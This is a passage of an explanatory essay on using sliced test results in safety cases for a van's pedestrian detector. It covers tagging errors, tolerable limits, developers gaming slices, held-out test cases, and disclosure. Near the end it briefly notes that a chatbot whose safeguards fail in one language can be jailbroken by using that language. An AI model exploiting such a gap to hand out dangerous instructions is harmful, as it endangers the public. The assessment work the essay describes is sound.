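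The low sun slice seems to meet its limit only if one ignores the tagging error. The engineer tagged cases by calculating the sun's position, and later found from a sample of recordings that clouds or buildings had blocked the sun in a quarter of them. Only about 375 of the 500 cases therefore contained glare. If the one miss was among them, the upper bound is 1.3%, which is above the limit. Had the table left out the tagging error, the manufacturer would have approved this slice too early.

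The manufacturer needs a separate table for the other hazard, braking hard for no reason.

### Where the table fits in a safety case

A safety case divides the claim that a system is safe into smaller claims, each with its own evidence. For the van, the main ones might be:

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The slices cover the dangerous conditions | Hazard analysis, searches for failures, incident records |
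| The limits are strict enough | Injury data and a decision about tolerable risk |
| The detector meets the limit in every listed slice | The safety slice report |
| A van with such a detector stops in time | Tests of the whole van |

*Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems* (2025) proposes writing each safety requirement as a performance requirement and the conditions in which it must hold. An example would be "misses at most 1% of children who step out from behind a vehicle by day". Each row of the results table would then test one requirement.

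In SMIRK's documents, for example, an assessor could find slices for men, women, children and people at the edge of the picture, but no limit on the miss rate for any of them. Borg and colleagues set numerical limits that depended only on distance. They linked the slices for men, women and children to a requirement that the data include every type of pedestrian, which a dataset can meet however often the detector misses people in those slices. They linked the slice for people at the edge of the picture, where the detector did worst, to a requirement that the data include every viewing angle.

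*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021) says that if a system misses a requirement under some conditions, developers may need to revisit the data, the training or the requirement itself. Changing the requirement deserves particular scrutiny because it can change the result without improving safety. For example, raising the limit for reflective clothing from 0.5% to 11% would turn "not met" into "met" without making any road worker safer. The manufacturer should have to justify such a change with evidence other than the failed test, such as better injury data.

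The results table can't show that the list of slices is complete. *A data-driven framework for identifying patient subgroups* describes a program that looked for weaknesses in a model that predicts which hospital patients will deteriorate. The program found 13 subgroups for which the model performed significantly worse. In one, the area under the curve was 0.81, compared with an average of 0.986. The search was useful, but it couldn't rule out other such subgroups.

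Engineers can still look for signs that the list is incomplete. They can add a row for a random sample of cases that match none of the slices, and after release they can count the failures that fit no slice. If there are many, the list is missing something. A low count makes the list more credible, though a rare and deadly condition may not have come up yet.

### Could developers game the slices?

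Developers could redraw the slices after seeing the results. *Fairness Hacking* (Meding and Hagendorff, 2023) describes two ways to make an unfair system look fair. A developer can add or remove attributes from the comparison, or try several fairness measures and report only the favourable ones. The same tricks can make a fair system look unfair. One of the paper's simulations gives 100 people 1,000 random yes-or-no attributes. At the usual 5% significance level, about 50 of those attributes would appear to matter by chance.

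A van manufacturer would be more likely to hide a failure by merging slices. Suppose the detector missed 5 of 6,000 people in other clothes at night. If the manufacturer replaced the slice for reflective clothing with one for everyone at night, the merged slice would have 19 misses in 6,200 cases, or 0.3%. Its upper bound would be 0.45%, which would meet the 0.5% limit.

The best defence is to fix the slices in advance. Before testing, the manufacturer would give the assessor a dated list of the slices, tagging rules, limits and planned numbers of cases. It could add slices later if it labelled them as additions, but it could not remove or merge any. Meding and Hagendorff discuss registering plans and publishing unfavourable results as remedies for selective reporting, but they consider defences against switching measures to be at an early stage. Safety engineers have less freedom to switch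 because the hazard determines which errors matter. They could still count a pedestrian as found when the detection came too late to brake, so the plan should also define a miss.

Developers could also tune the system to the published slices. This is useful if a manufacturer improves detection of all children who step out from behind vehicles, but it is a problem if the manufacturer tunes the detector to the particular dummy or street in the test. Assessors can therefore publish the definition of a slice but withhold the test cases.

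SMIRK's developers did something similar internally. They used different simulated people for training and for the final test, and engineers from a company that had no part in building the model led the final testing. Withheld cases don't stay useful forever, though. The project later published its data, which lets others check the work but means a new version needs a new test. Even if the cases stay secret, developers can learn what the cases contain by repeatedly submitting new versions and keeping the changes that improve the score.

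### How much should developers publish?

If manufacturers object that their models and data are trade secrets, an assessor can still do a lot without either. Liu and colleagues argue that auditors get most of the benefit of full access if they can submit new cases and see the results. They also recommend that developers describe the training data in a datasheet, which doesn't require handing over the data. A manufacturer could give the assessor this access and publish only the two tables, since a figure such as the miss rate for children reveals very little about how a detector works.

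Publishing these tables reveals a weakness that competitors could advertise and lawyers could use, which is a serious reason for a company not to publish them unless its competitors do too. A regulator can largely remove the competitive disadvantage by requiring the same tables from every manufacturer, but the legal risk would remain.

Publication could also help attackers. The danger is small for an emergency brake, and road workers would benefit greatly from knowing that it may not respond to their clothing. The danger is larger for a system that people try to defeat. If a chatbot's developer reports that its safeguards fail in a particular language, anyone who wants dangerous instructions will know which language to use.

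In such cases, the developer can give the assessor the full result immediately and delay publishing the details until it has fixed the failure. After publication, it can still keep the exact prompts private so that the assessor can reuse them. The delay needs a deadline, or the developer could use security as an excuse to leave the failure unfixed. The developer also shouldn't delay warnings that people need in order to protect themselves.
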